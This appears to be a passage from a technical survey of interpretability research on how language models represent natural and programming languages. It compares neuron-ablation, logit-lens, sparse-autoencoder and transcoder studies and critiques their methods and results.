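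The neurons CRANE selected for Chinese had a LangSpec-F1 of 0.078, lower than the 0.153 for random neurons. Ablating them harmed performance in both English and Vietnamese more than in Chinese. These results contradict Le and Li's claim that CRANE beats LAPE and random ablation in every setting.

They also applied the same sets to the chat version of the model, where the Vietnamese set looked far more selective. It lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. But the English and Chinese sets also hurt Vietnamese most, lowering it by 7.0 and 3.3 points. Vietnamese seems to be the most fragile of the three languages in this model, which probably explains part of the Vietnamese set's apparent selectivity. Even so, the Vietnamese set hurt Vietnamese more than either of the other sets did.

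### Chinese and English in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ran a similar test on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that activation. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. They then zeroed the highest-ranking neurons for Chinese or for English and compared how much the loss rose in each language on sentences not used for the ranking.

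In all 17 models, the Chinese set harmed Chinese significantly more than English, by 1.0 to 9.8 nats. The English set harmed English significantly more than Chinese in five models, and the difference was indistinguishable from zero in the other 12.

These 12 results do not show that the models lack neurons for English. The test used only 12 sentences per language, so it could easily miss a real difference. In Llama-3.1-70B, the English set harmed English 4.2 nats *less* than it harmed Chinese, and even that difference was not significant.

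Chinese may also be more easily damaged than English in many of these models. If every ablation harms Chinese by an extra x, this adds x to the difference for the Chinese set and subtracts x from the difference for the English set. Adding the two differences cancels x. In Llama-3.1-70B the sum is 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6 nats, so overall the two sets still did more harm to their own languages than to each other's. This sum was significantly above zero in all 17 models. It is better evidence for language-selective damage than either difference alone, although it cannot show how much comes from each set.

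The contrast between Chinese and English also depended on how the neurons were ranked. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues tried ranking them by how much more strongly they fire in one language than in the other. With this ranking, Chinese sets and English sets each had a significant selective effect in seven of the nine models. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal of the asymmetry, but these counts look more like parity.

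### Why the results conflict

One obvious difference between Tang and colleagues and Le and Li is that the former measured perplexity and the latter exam scores. The distribution-aware study makes it possible to compare such measures, because it tested LAPE's sets in Llama-3.1-8B with several of them. Besides loss and Belebele, it used MGSM, a set of school maths problems that the model solves step by step in the language of the question. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. The table shows the harm each set did to its own language:

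| Language | Neurons ablated | Rise in loss (nats) | Drop on Belebele (points) | Drop on MGSM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 2.7 | not tested |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 4.6 | not tested |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 6.2 | 23.6 |

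The measures largely agree on which languages are most affected, but multiple choice is much less sensitive. Disabling the Japanese set multiplied perplexity by almost nine but lowered the Belebele score by only 6.2 points. A multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of a few options, so damage that makes all of them less likely by the same factor leaves the answer unchanged. The same damage can change the output when a model has to write out a solution.

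Still, LAPE's neurons mattered on Belebele in this model. Across the seven languages, ablating them lowered accuracy by an average of 2.75 points in their own language and 0.07 points in the others. Ablation turned 392 right answers into wrong ones and 219 wrong answers into right ones, an imbalance far too large to be chance. Le and Li's near-zero results therefore do not hold for every model. English, their most striking case, is also the language where LAPE's set was weakest on all three measures here.

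The choice of measure cannot explain the whole conflict. Le and Li also repeated Tang's rating test, using GPT-4o as the judge. In LLaMA-2 7B, ablating LAPE's Chinese set raised the Chinese rating from 2.37 to 2.67, whereas Tang's team saw a large drop in the 70B version. The base model's ratings were already too low to fall much, but in the chat version the Chinese rating started at 6.83 and fell only to 6.73. The difference between the two teams' findings may be due to model size or to how they applied LAPE, but there isn't enough evidence in their results to tell which.

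The number of neurons also complicates these comparisons. LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English and 1,057 to Indonesian, so one would expect less damage to English. Dividing the damage by the number of neurons is only a rough correction, because the two do not grow in proportion. When Armstrong and colleagues quadrupled the Chinese set in Mistral-7B, from 0.5% to 2% of all neurons, the damage grew only from 6.1 to 8.6 nats. Measuring damage per neuron therefore favours small sets, including those of the distribution-aware method, which chose fewer neurons than LAPE.

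Le and Li's random neurons did more harm than an equal number chosen by LAPE. The likely reason is that a random sample includes neurons that are active in every language, which LAPE avoids. General exam skills probably depend on those neurons.

Testing neurons by setting them to zero is a further problem, especially for English. As the previous section described, most of the English neurons chosen by the distribution-aware method are barely active on English text, so zeroing them did almost no harm. Setting them to their average over other languages, which in effect signals to later layers that the text is not English, did much more harm. It also lowered the model's scores by 6.6 points on the English part of Belebele and 12.0 on MGSM.

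The model needs these neurons to stay inactive on English text. Whether that makes them necessary for English depends partly on how "necessary" is defined. Part of the harm may come from the false signal rather than from losing anything the neurons normally contribute. The German neuron in Pythia is a simpler case, because fixing it at its average on English text mostly removes a signal.

The same problem may explain some of the missing English effects in the 17 models. Wu and colleagues ablated neurons by setting them to zero, so their test was likely to miss any neuron that is already close to zero on English. Their ranking was likely to miss it too, because it multiplies by the activation and so gives such a neuron a low score. Wu and colleagues say their language results still need to be checked by ablating to an average value and using a larger set of sentences.

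For Chinese, the answer depends more on whether a set may include neurons that are also used for other languages. In the distribution-aware study, replacing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's 27 Chinese-only neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 0.009 nats. Doing the same to the 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The model depends on a small set of neurons for Chinese, but it also depends on them for Japanese. Wu and colleagues compared Chinese only with English, so their Chinese sets could include many of these shared neurons without the results showing it.

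French and Spanish gave the opposite result in the same model. The 129 neurons they share had little effect, while the 780 specific to French raised the loss on French by 1.21 nats. This suggests that the two languages are more separate than Tang's ratings imply. In those ratings, the Spanish set harmed French nearly as much as the French set did.

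## Where do language-selective components sit, and what do they respond to?

Ablation can show that a model depends on certain neurons for Japanese without showing what those neurons do. Their position is a first clue, since early layers mainly process the input and late layers mainly prepare the output. Researchers have also changed the script or word order of a text to see which neurons still respond.

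### Early layers, late layers or both

In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found that language-selective neurons cluster near both ends of the model. The model has 80 layers with nearly 29,000 neurons each. Layer 2 alone contains about 7,000 of the 23,000 neurons they selected, which is a quarter of that layer. Layers 5 to 47 contain about 100 each. The number then rises slowly, and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000.

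Gurgurov and colleagues applied the same score, LAPE, to four newer models and 21 languages, and found a cluster of language-selective neurons only in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, most of these neurons sit between layers 17 and 28. The first 16 layers have few, apart from small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9. Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a family of models built for multilingual use, gave similar results.

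The age of the models does not fully explain the difference. Gurgurov's team point out that Tang's results for BLOOM, a 2022 model trained on a more even mix of languages, already showed the neurons clustering in the late layers. They suggest that architecture or training data could be responsible.

Vocabulary size may also matter. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, so it splits many Chinese or Thai words into pieces that the early layers have to reassemble. BLOOM and the four newer models have at least 128,000 tokens and should need less reassembly. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that tokenisation that favours English causes early layers to specialise in reassembling words. But none of these studies varied the vocabulary alone, and Kojima and colleagues, who used average precision instead of LAPE, found language-selective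 neurons at both ends of BLOOM, which counts against this explanation.

### A shared space in the middle

Many researchers explain the two clusters with a three-stage account. Early layers convert text in any language into a shared representation, middle layers work on its meaning, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. The model would then need language-selective neurons mainly at the two ends. (Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models shows a similar pattern across layers, which a later section covers.)

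Tang and colleagues tested this by giving LLaMA-2 70B the same questions in several languages and comparing the resulting sentence vectors in each layer. The similarity between languages rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then slowly falls, which is roughly the reverse of how the neuron counts change across layers.

The best-known evidence for a shared middle comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which used the *logit lens*. A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's vector, skipping the remaining layers.

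In one test, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur". The correct next token was 花, "flower". The team chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read off the probability of each version at every layer. In LLaMA-2 70B they found three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, neither word had a noticeable probability. The entropy of the prediction was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform guess among 32,000 tokens.
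- In layers 41 to 70, the entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because English made up 89.7% of the training data. They prefer this reading to the more obvious one, that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. They support it by measuring how closely the model's vector aligns with the vectors of possible output tokens. This alignment stays at around 20% until layer 70 and then rises to 30%. Much of the vector in the middle layers therefore has no direct bearing on the next word in any language, and the logit lens cannot detect this part.

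The English phase is not always present, either. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese version became probable at least as early as the English one. Tang and colleagues found that English's central role also depends on the model. They shifted each language's sentence vectors so that their average matched that of a target language, then measured how well translations lined up. In LLaMA-2 70B, translations lined up best with English as the target, but in BLOOM several languages, including Chinese, worked about equally well.

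In LLaMA-2 70B, the neuron counts and the logit lens give different end points for the first stage. Language-selective neurons almost disappear by layer 5, but no answer is readable with the logit lens until about layer 40. The model may convert the input long before it computes the answer, or the conversion may continue in neurons that LAPE does not select.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs’ Multilingual Capabilities?*, studied which neurons languages share in a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems in ten languages. They call a neuron *specific* if it is often active in one language, *related* if in two to nine, and *general* if in all ten. Specific and related neurons were most common in the early and late layers, while general neurons dominated the middle layers. General neurons became numerous again in the last layer, possibly because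 all the languages draw on the same vocabulary.

The team then trained the model to prefer non-English answers that matched its English ones, as judged by a translation model. Afterwards it had 486 fewer specific neurons and 971 more general ones. When the team trained on only Chinese and German, accuracy on maths problems also rose in untrained languages, from 50.4% to 59.2% in Swahili and from 62.8% to 71.2% in Spanish. The average untrained language lost 36 specific neurons and gained 205 related ones, almost the same changes as in Chinese and German.

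These results fit the idea of a shared middle that training can strengthen, but the team did not test whether the new shared neurons caused the gains. Better maths skills could have raised accuracy in every language and changed the neuron counts as a side effect.

### Language or script?

A neuron that fires on Hindi could be responding to the language or to Devanagari, the script Hindi is normally written in. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* separates the two by rewriting the same sentences in Latin letters. It runs LAPE separately on the original and romanised text, then compares the two sets of neurons using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

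In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of neurons selected for a language's two scripts was below 0.3 for most non-Latin languages. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.3 share about 46% of their members. The researchers call the sets nearly disjoint, which fits Hindi but is too strong for languages near 0.3. Even so, a neuron that responded to Hindi as a language should fire on it in either script, and many of the selected neurons did not. The overlap was largest around layer 9 of 16, where a shared space should be most visible, but reached only about 0.3.

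The overlap stayed low in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which translated romanised text considerably better. This suggests that the low overlap isn't simply due to the smaller model failing to understand romanised text, which is rarer in training data.

Romanised text also shared almost no selected neurons with English, so the researchers conclude that it occupies a separate space. But LAPE makes this low overlap likely. A neuron that responded to Latin letters in general would fire on English, Spanish and every romanised language, so its entropy would be too high for LAPE to select it. The test therefore shows only that romanised Hindi and English share few of the neurons LAPE selects, and they may share others.

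In a second test, the researchers shuffled the word order. Most of the selected neurons stayed the same, which suggests that they respond to words or characters more than to grammar. Among sparse autoencoder features, the similarity often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Russian, but was lower for several languages in Latin script. The Chinese and Thai results mean little unless the researchers first split the sentences into words, because these languages, unlike Russian, don't put spaces between words.

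Finally, they ablated the neurons that had stayed the same ("stable") and those that LAPE selected only for the original text. For the romanisation test, they replaced each neuron's activation in Hindi with its average in English, and the reverse. For the shuffling test, they set the activations to zero. The table shows perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B as a multiple of its normal value:

| Test used to sort the neurons | Neurons ablated | Hindi | English |
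|---|---|---|---|
| Romanisation | Stable | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Romanisation | Original script only | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| Shuffling | Stable | 2.79 | 1.12 |
| Shuffling | Original order only | 1.08 | 0.96 |

Ablating random neurons gave values between 0.95 and 1.06. The researchers conclude that neurons matter more for generation if they are stable under shuffling and romanisation. The shuffling results support this, but in the romanisation test the neurons tied to the original script had much larger effects than the stable ones.

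In both tests, the larger effect may have come from ablating more neurons. Shuffling changes few neurons, so the stable set is probably large. At a similarity of 0.7, it would be nearly five times the size of the set found only in the original order. Romanisation changes many neurons, so the stable set is probably the smaller one in that test.

The fall in Hindi perplexity to 0.31 times its normal value is also odd because ablation normally makes prediction worse. The researchers attribute it to the model switching to fluent English. But this could lower perplexity only if they measured it on the model's own output, since a model that expects English should predict a fixed Hindi text worse. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the corresponding neurons instead raised Hindi perplexity to 7.74 times its normal value. Both results suggest that these neurons affect which language the model uses, but the perplexity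 figures don't reliably measure how much.

Some of the stable neurons seem to carry information about language itself. Simple linear models trained on neuron activations could predict properties of a language, such as its family or sound system, and neurons that were stable across scripts gave the best predictions. Family was predictable from early layers, but the sound system only from the deepest ones.

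### Which languages share neurons

If many language-selective neurons respond to script, languages that share characters should also share neurons. Tang and colleagues attributed the overlap of about 25% between their sets of Chinese and Japanese neurons to shared characters. Script could also contribute to the large overlap between Swedish and Danish, although these languages also share much of their vocabulary and grammar.

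Gurgurov and colleagues report that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons of their own and share few with languages in Latin script. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi had 781 and Chinese 681, compared with 284 for German. Russian (394) and Arabic (400) were exceptions, with fewer than Danish (431) or Maltese (617). The choice of languages also affects these counts, since LAPE is less likely to select a neuron that all the Germanic languages in the study share.

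Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by ablating specific neurons alone, then together with related ones. The table shows how many points maths accuracy fell in the language whose neurons they ablated. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the right language.

| Language | Accuracy before (%) | Drop, specific neurons | Drop, specific and related neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6 | 0 | 1 |
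| Spanish | 62.8 | −1 | 4 |
| German | 61.2 | 5 | 18 |
| French | 56.8 | 6 | 15 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | −1 | 2 |
| Chinese | 59.6 | 1 | 38 |
| Russian | 59.2 | 3 | 42 |
| Japanese | 55.6 | 0 | 53 |
| Thai | 53.2 | 22 | 52 |
| Bengali | 43.6 | 9 | 36 |

Disabling the neurons that fire for only one language had little effect, except in Thai. Disabling the related neurons as well brought Japanese and Thai accuracy close to zero. All five languages in non-Latin scripts lost at least 36 points, while none of the five in Latin script lost more than 18. Part of this gap could reflect differences in the size of the neuron sets. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been correct but in the wrong language.

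In Zhang and colleagues' results, ablating the neurons related to one language also lowered performance in several other Asian languages, although they say it has no significant effect on other languages. Ablating the Chinese set lowered Japanese performance by 19 points, and ablating the Japanese set lowered Chinese by 23, as expected from their shared script. But Thai also dropped when the Japanese or Bengali set was ablated, although the three languages are unrelated and use different scripts. Ablating the Japanese set lowered Thai by 29 points, and ablating the Bengali set lowered Thai by 40 points and Bengali itself by 36.

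These languages may share neurons because of how the model tokenizes them. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, so it probably splits much of their text into single characters or bytes, and the same neurons could help reassemble the pieces in all three. Accuracy on Thai may also be easy to disrupt, since it fell in several of the ablations. Accuracy on Swahili did not, although it was slightly lower to begin with.

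### Language features in sparse autoencoders

Because many neurons are polysemantic, a sparse autoencoder could in principle find a more selective unit for each language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* tests this on Llama-3.2-1B and 15 languages. A feature counts as language-specific if it is active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in one language, and every other language activates it less than half as often.

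Only 540 of about two million features qualified as language-specific. Most sit in the middle and late layers, as language-selective neurons do in the same model. Features active in two to eight languages are distributed similarly, while those active in nine or more are most common in the early and middle layers. Suppressing the language-specific features raised perplexity mainly in the intended language.

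To find out what these features respond to, the researchers had one language model describe each feature from examples and another use the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new text. The predictions were right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions suggest that "English" is too broad a label for two English features from the last layer, since one responds to conversational text with filler words and hesitations, and the other to formal writing with dates, lists and references.

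Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a score that compares the strength of activation. For feature s and language L, it is

ν = (mean activation of s on L) − (average of its mean activations on the other languages)

A feature with a mean activation of 10 on French and 1 on each other language scores 9 for French. Unlike LAPE, this score depends on the scale of the activations, so a feature that averages 50 on French and 45 on each other language scores 5 and ranks above one that averages 4 on French and 0 on the others. Deng's team computed the score on sentences translated into ten languages, which keeps the content the same. For most languages, one feature in a layer scored far above the rest.

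They then removed a language's top two features from the residual stream, one layer at a time, by *directional ablation*:

x′ = x − d(dᵀx)

Removing a feature means subtracting from the residual stream vector x its component along the feature's direction d, where d has length 1. If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the loss far more in the target language than in the others, by an amount that varied by layer. In some layers, removing both French features raised the loss in French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, which suggests that one can partly compensate for the other. The loss in Japanese hardly changed, but the loss in Spanish rose in some layers. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so the two languages share a feature there.

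Deng and colleagues also tested whether these features respond only to words in their own language. They replaced the final noun of sentences with its translation into another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French noun activated the Spanish features more strongly than it did alone, and the French features less. Korean nouns showed the same effect, but smaller. The features therefore respond to the surrounding text as well as the current word, so script alone cannot explain their activation. The test used only five sentences per language, so the difference between French and Korean may not be reliable.

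It remains unclear whether features separate languages better than neurons do. Two directions per layer may not be much simpler than hundreds of neurons, because a direction in the residual stream collects the output of many neurons in earlier layers. A single French feature may therefore combine the output of a large set of French neurons. The rule that selected 540 features was also much stricter than LAPE's usual 1%, and that alone would give cleaner results.

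The features can identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language classifier. This is not a demanding test, however, since a single neuron in a small Pythia model could separate German from English. Features did no better than neurons in the romanisation test. Their overlap between scripts was low in every layer, without the small rise that neurons showed in the middle layers. For languages in Latin script, features were also less stable than neurons when the words were shuffled.

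### How the parts work together

All the studies so far select components because they differ between languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes English, French and Chinese versions of a sentence whose missing word is the opposite of "small".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The study imitated the model's feed-forward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. It then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. In all three languages, the same features for "small" and for opposites activated features for "large". Other features tracked the prompt's language and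 combined with the shared ones to produce "large", "grand" or 大.

To test this account, the researchers changed one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the word for "cold". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports a similar arrangement in other models, where a few features in the final layers encode the language and changing them can switch the output to another language.

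English still had a special role in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for "large" had stronger direct links to English output words, while French and Chinese outputs depended more on language-specific features. This fits Wendler's finding that the middle layers favour English. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

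The transcoder only approximates the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Asking for the opposite of "small" is also an easy test with a one-word answer, and the model may rely less on shared features for longer texts.

LAPE leaves out components that are equally active in every language, so it would leave out a feature for "small" that works in English, French and Chinese. The shared features in Claude are therefore compatible with the separate neurons for Hindi and romanised Hindi. The romanisation test shows how far the language-selective parts of a model depend on script, but not whether the two versions of a Hindi sentence activate the same concepts.

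## Are there components for code and for single programming languages?

A neuron might fire on all code, or on Python but not on Java. A study that compares code only with English or Chinese text cannot tell these cases apart. Programming languages should be harder to separate than natural ones because many share keywords such as "if", "for" and "return", nearly all use the same characters, and programmers tend to write names and comments in English.

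Some of the first examples came from Gurnee and colleagues, who applied sparse probing to the Pythia models. They trained probes to identify the programming language of code files from GitHub. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. The token is the same in each case, so the neuron must depend on the surrounding text. Larger Pythia models generally needed fewer neurons to identify a programming language.

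### Code as a whole

When Armstrong and colleagues ablated code-selective neurons, the model got worse mainly at code and arithmetic. These neurons are spread fairly evenly across the layers, as the English ones are, while the Spanish and Chinese ones cluster in the last layers. Performance on code and English also fell more slowly as the team ablated more neurons, so small sets of neurons account for less of the model's ability in those two domains.

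But their code was all Python, so the neurons could be specific to Python rather than to code. They could also respond to something broader, since Han and colleagues found distinct neurons for "formal reasoning" tasks, which include arithmetic and logic as well as coding. In the early layers, Han and colleagues found neurons only for language tasks.

### Eleven programming languages

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, compared programming languages in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on code. They used GitHub files in C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, plus English Wikipedia articles. They ranked neurons with LAPE, which by default would have selected a different number for each language, about 400 on average. They took 400 for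 every language instead, so that differences in damage could not come from the size of the sets.

Ablating 400 neurons usually raised perplexity most in the language they were selected for and had little effect on the others. In Llama 3.1, ablating larger sets usually widened the gap between the intended language and the rest, but much less so for Java, C#, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama, the effects were small throughout. Ablating more than 12,500 neurons, or about 3.5% of the total, sometimes raised perplexity more in other languages than in the intended one. In CodeLlama, only English had a clearly selective set of neurons.

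Kargaran and colleagues suggest that Java and C# lack separate neurons because the model represents them much as it represents other programming languages. They tested this with 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages. For each pair of languages, they checked whether each snippet's vector was closer to its translation's vector than to any other snippet's. The fraction of snippets that pass is the pair's *alignment score*. C# had the highest scores overall, with C, C++ and Java close behind. Python had lower scores, and its best match was JavaScript.

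This explanation fits Java and C# but is hard to extend to other languages. The parallel snippets include no HTML, and the listed exceptions do not include C, although it is closely related to C++. The snippets also share variable names, and usually comments, across languages, which would make them easier to match even if the model ignored what the programs do.

LAPE may also contribute to the failure, because it tends not to select neurons that several languages share. It would rank a neuron that fires equally on Java, C#, C++ and C below one that fires only on Java, even if the model depends heavily on the shared neuron.

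Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4 of the models' 32 layers, with a second group in layers 18 to 22. The neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers. A plausible reason is that early neurons respond to features that several languages share, such as curly brackets, while the last layers have to produce a token that is valid in one language. Llama 3.1 had more exclusive neurons in these last layers than CodeLlama, which may be why its ablations were more selective. Ablating only the exclusive neurons would test this.

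The early cluster is surprising because Gurgurov's team applied the same score to natural languages in the same Llama model and found few selective neurons in the first 16 layers. The difference must come largely from the texts. Simple cues such as punctuation may be enough to distinguish some programming languages before the model has done much processing.

### English words between two programming languages

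Kargaran and colleagues also used the logit lens, the method behind the finding that Llama's middle layers favour English when it translates French into Chinese. They gave the models four short translations from one programming language to another, then a fifth snippet to translate. At each layer, they compared the ten most probable tokens with an English dictionary and with keyword lists for 22 programming languages.

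Neither kind of word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15, both became more probable, with English words the more probable of the two, before the correct token replaced them. When CodeLlama translated a loop from Java into Rust, for example, the middle layers gave "range", "until" and "interval", although Rust writes a range as two dots.

The example suggests that the model represents the idea of a range before it chooses Rust's notation. The overall counts are weaker evidence that English plays a role, because an English dictionary contains far more words than any keyword list and will match more tokens by chance. C++ and C#, which have some of the longest keyword lists, also appeared often in the middle layers. Many keywords are also English words, so a token such as "while" does not show which language the model is representing.

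### Choosing neurons by their effect on the loss

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, argue that LAPE works poorly for code because programming languages have so much in common. They studied C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model specialised for code. Their *programming language specialisation* (PLS) score for neuron n and language L is

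PLS(n, L) = average over code samples s in L of |aₙ(s)| × |∂loss(s)/∂aₙ(s)|

This score multiplies a neuron's activation, aₙ(s), by the gradient of the loss, like the ranking that Wu's team used for Chinese and English. An activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.05 give a score of 0.10. A neuron qualifies for its highest-scoring language if that score is at least 1.5 times the next highest, so this one would qualify if its second-highest score were 0.06. The team then kept the neurons in the top 1% by score.

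Because the formula takes absolute values, a neuron that makes predictions worse can score as high as one that improves them. The loss is also a sum over tokens, which favours languages with longer samples. This may partly explain why Llama had 4,656 neurons for Python and only 315 for Go. Unlike in Kargaran's work, "neuron" here also includes units in the attention blocks. The reported percentages imply about 1.37 million units in Llama-3.1-8B, three times the number of hidden-layer neurons, so the counts from the two studies are not comparable.

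Yin and colleagues zeroed each set and had the model write programs for HumanEval-X, a collection of the same problems in several languages. The model had three attempts at each problem, and its score was the percentage of problems for which at least one program passed all the tests. The table shows how many points Llama's scores fell, with the drop for an equal number of random units in brackets:

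| Set ablated | Units | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | **40.9** (16.5) | 17.7 (7.3) | −1.8 (9.8) | 9.8 (10.4) | 9.8 (15.9) |
| Java | 1,008 | 4.3 (11.6) | **22.0** (−1.8) | 1.2 (0.6) | −0.6 (7.3) | −4.9 (4.3) |
| Python | 4,656 | 18.3 (11.0) | 12.8 (9.1) | **38.4** (8.5) | 7.9 (3.7) | 31.7 (3.7) |
| Go | 315 | 9.1 (4.9) | 0.0 (−4.3) | 1.8 (−1.8) | **30.5** (1.8) | −3.0 (−1.8) |

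Ablating each set harmed its own language most, and did far more harm than ablating random units. Java, which Kargaran's team could not isolate in the same model, lost 22 points when its own set was ablated, while the other languages lost little. Differences of a few points mean little, though, because the random results are erratic. For example, ablating 2,290 random units harmed C++ more than ablating 4,656 did.

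Qwen2.5-Coder's results were also selective. For example, its Go score fell from 71.3% to 4.3%, while no other language lost more than about 10 points. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's neurons are so widely shared because it was trained heavily on code. Qwen2.5-Coder was also trained heavily on code, so this cannot be the whole explanation unless the different scores and tests account for the contrast.

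A program that does not compile fails every test, so a small error can greatly lower these scores. Go's compiler, for example, rejects programs with unused variables or imports. If the 315 units mainly help the model follow one such rule, ablating them could stop nearly every Go program it writes from compiling, without removing much of what the model knows about Go. Perplexity would reflect this damage in proportion to the number of tokens affected.

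When Yin and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama for comparison, the sets it selected did poorly. Ablating the Java set slightly raised the Java score, and ablating the Python set harmed JavaScript more than Python. They conclude that activity alone cannot identify the right neurons. But their percentages for LAPE imply the same total of 1.37 million units, many of which don't pass through an activation function. Zero is not a natural boundary between active and inactive for those units, so LAPE may have been at a disadvantage.

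Yin's team also found 12,087 units in Llama that scored highly in all five languages. Ablating them reduced all the model's scores to zero, which the team takes as evidence that the units encode universal programming constructs. However, ablating an equal number of random units cut the scores by 54 to 77 per cent. The model may need the 12,087 units for any text, like the neurons that Armstrong's team excluded, which respond strongly to everything. Testing the model on ordinary English after the ablation would show whether the units have anything to do with programming.

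The ability to write a programming language may also be separate from the choice to use it. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, computed the difference between a model's average residual-stream vectors for Python and C++ prompts. Adding this difference while the model wrote code shifted its output towards one of the two languages. This worked in three models, though less strongly in Llama 3.1 8B. The same method also shifted the choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries commonly used from Python. A direction can therefore control a choice without the options being separate languages or having separate neurons.

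### Do related languages share neurons?

Yin and colleagues say that the damage from ablation reflects how programming languages are related. Their best support comes from C++ and Java, which both use a syntax derived from C. Ablating the C++ set lowered performance on Java by about 18 points in both models, far more than ablating random units did. Ablating the Java set lowered performance on C++ by only 4 to 5 points, and in Llama, ablating random units lowered it more.

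Python and JavaScript fit the explanation less well. JavaScript takes much of its syntax, including its brackets, from the C family, yet in Llama, losing the Python set harmed JavaScript far more than losing the C++ set did. Losing the Python set even did more harm to JavaScript (31.7 points) than losing JavaScript's own set (17.7). Python and JavaScript both let programmers leave out the types of variables, and Kargaran's alignment scores also paired them, so the connection may have more to do with how people use the languages than with their ancestry.

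In Qwen2.5-Coder, ablating the Python set lowered the JavaScript score by only 1.2 points, compared with 15.9 for ablating random units. The model solved 98% of the JavaScript problems before any ablation, 19 points more than in any other language, so those problems may have been too easy to reveal the damage. If the difference between the models is real, the languages' ancestry cannot explain it, because both models have the same languages.

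### Middle layers that ignore the language

Yin and colleagues also looked for *concept layers*, which represent what a program does largely independently of how it is written. They replaced the names in each function with random strings, checked that the renamed function still passed its tests, and compared its average vector with the original's. They also compared solutions to the same problem in different languages. Both similarities were high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen.

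Yin and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict each token's place in the program's syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the code. It did best on vectors from the early layers and worst at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen. They conclude that early layers process syntax and middle layers process meaning. The early-layer result may be less impressive than it sounds, because the likely place of a token such as "for" can be predicted from the token itself.

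The two teams agree that the early and late parts of the model deal with differences between languages, but they disagree about where versions of the same program are most alike. Yin's similarity peaks in the middle of Llama, whereas Kargaran's alignment score rises almost continuously until just before the last layer, where it averages about 0.9. Yin's similarity could be high because all programs have similar vectors in those layers, but Kargaran's score rules this out, since a translation has to be closer to the original program than every unrelated snippet is.

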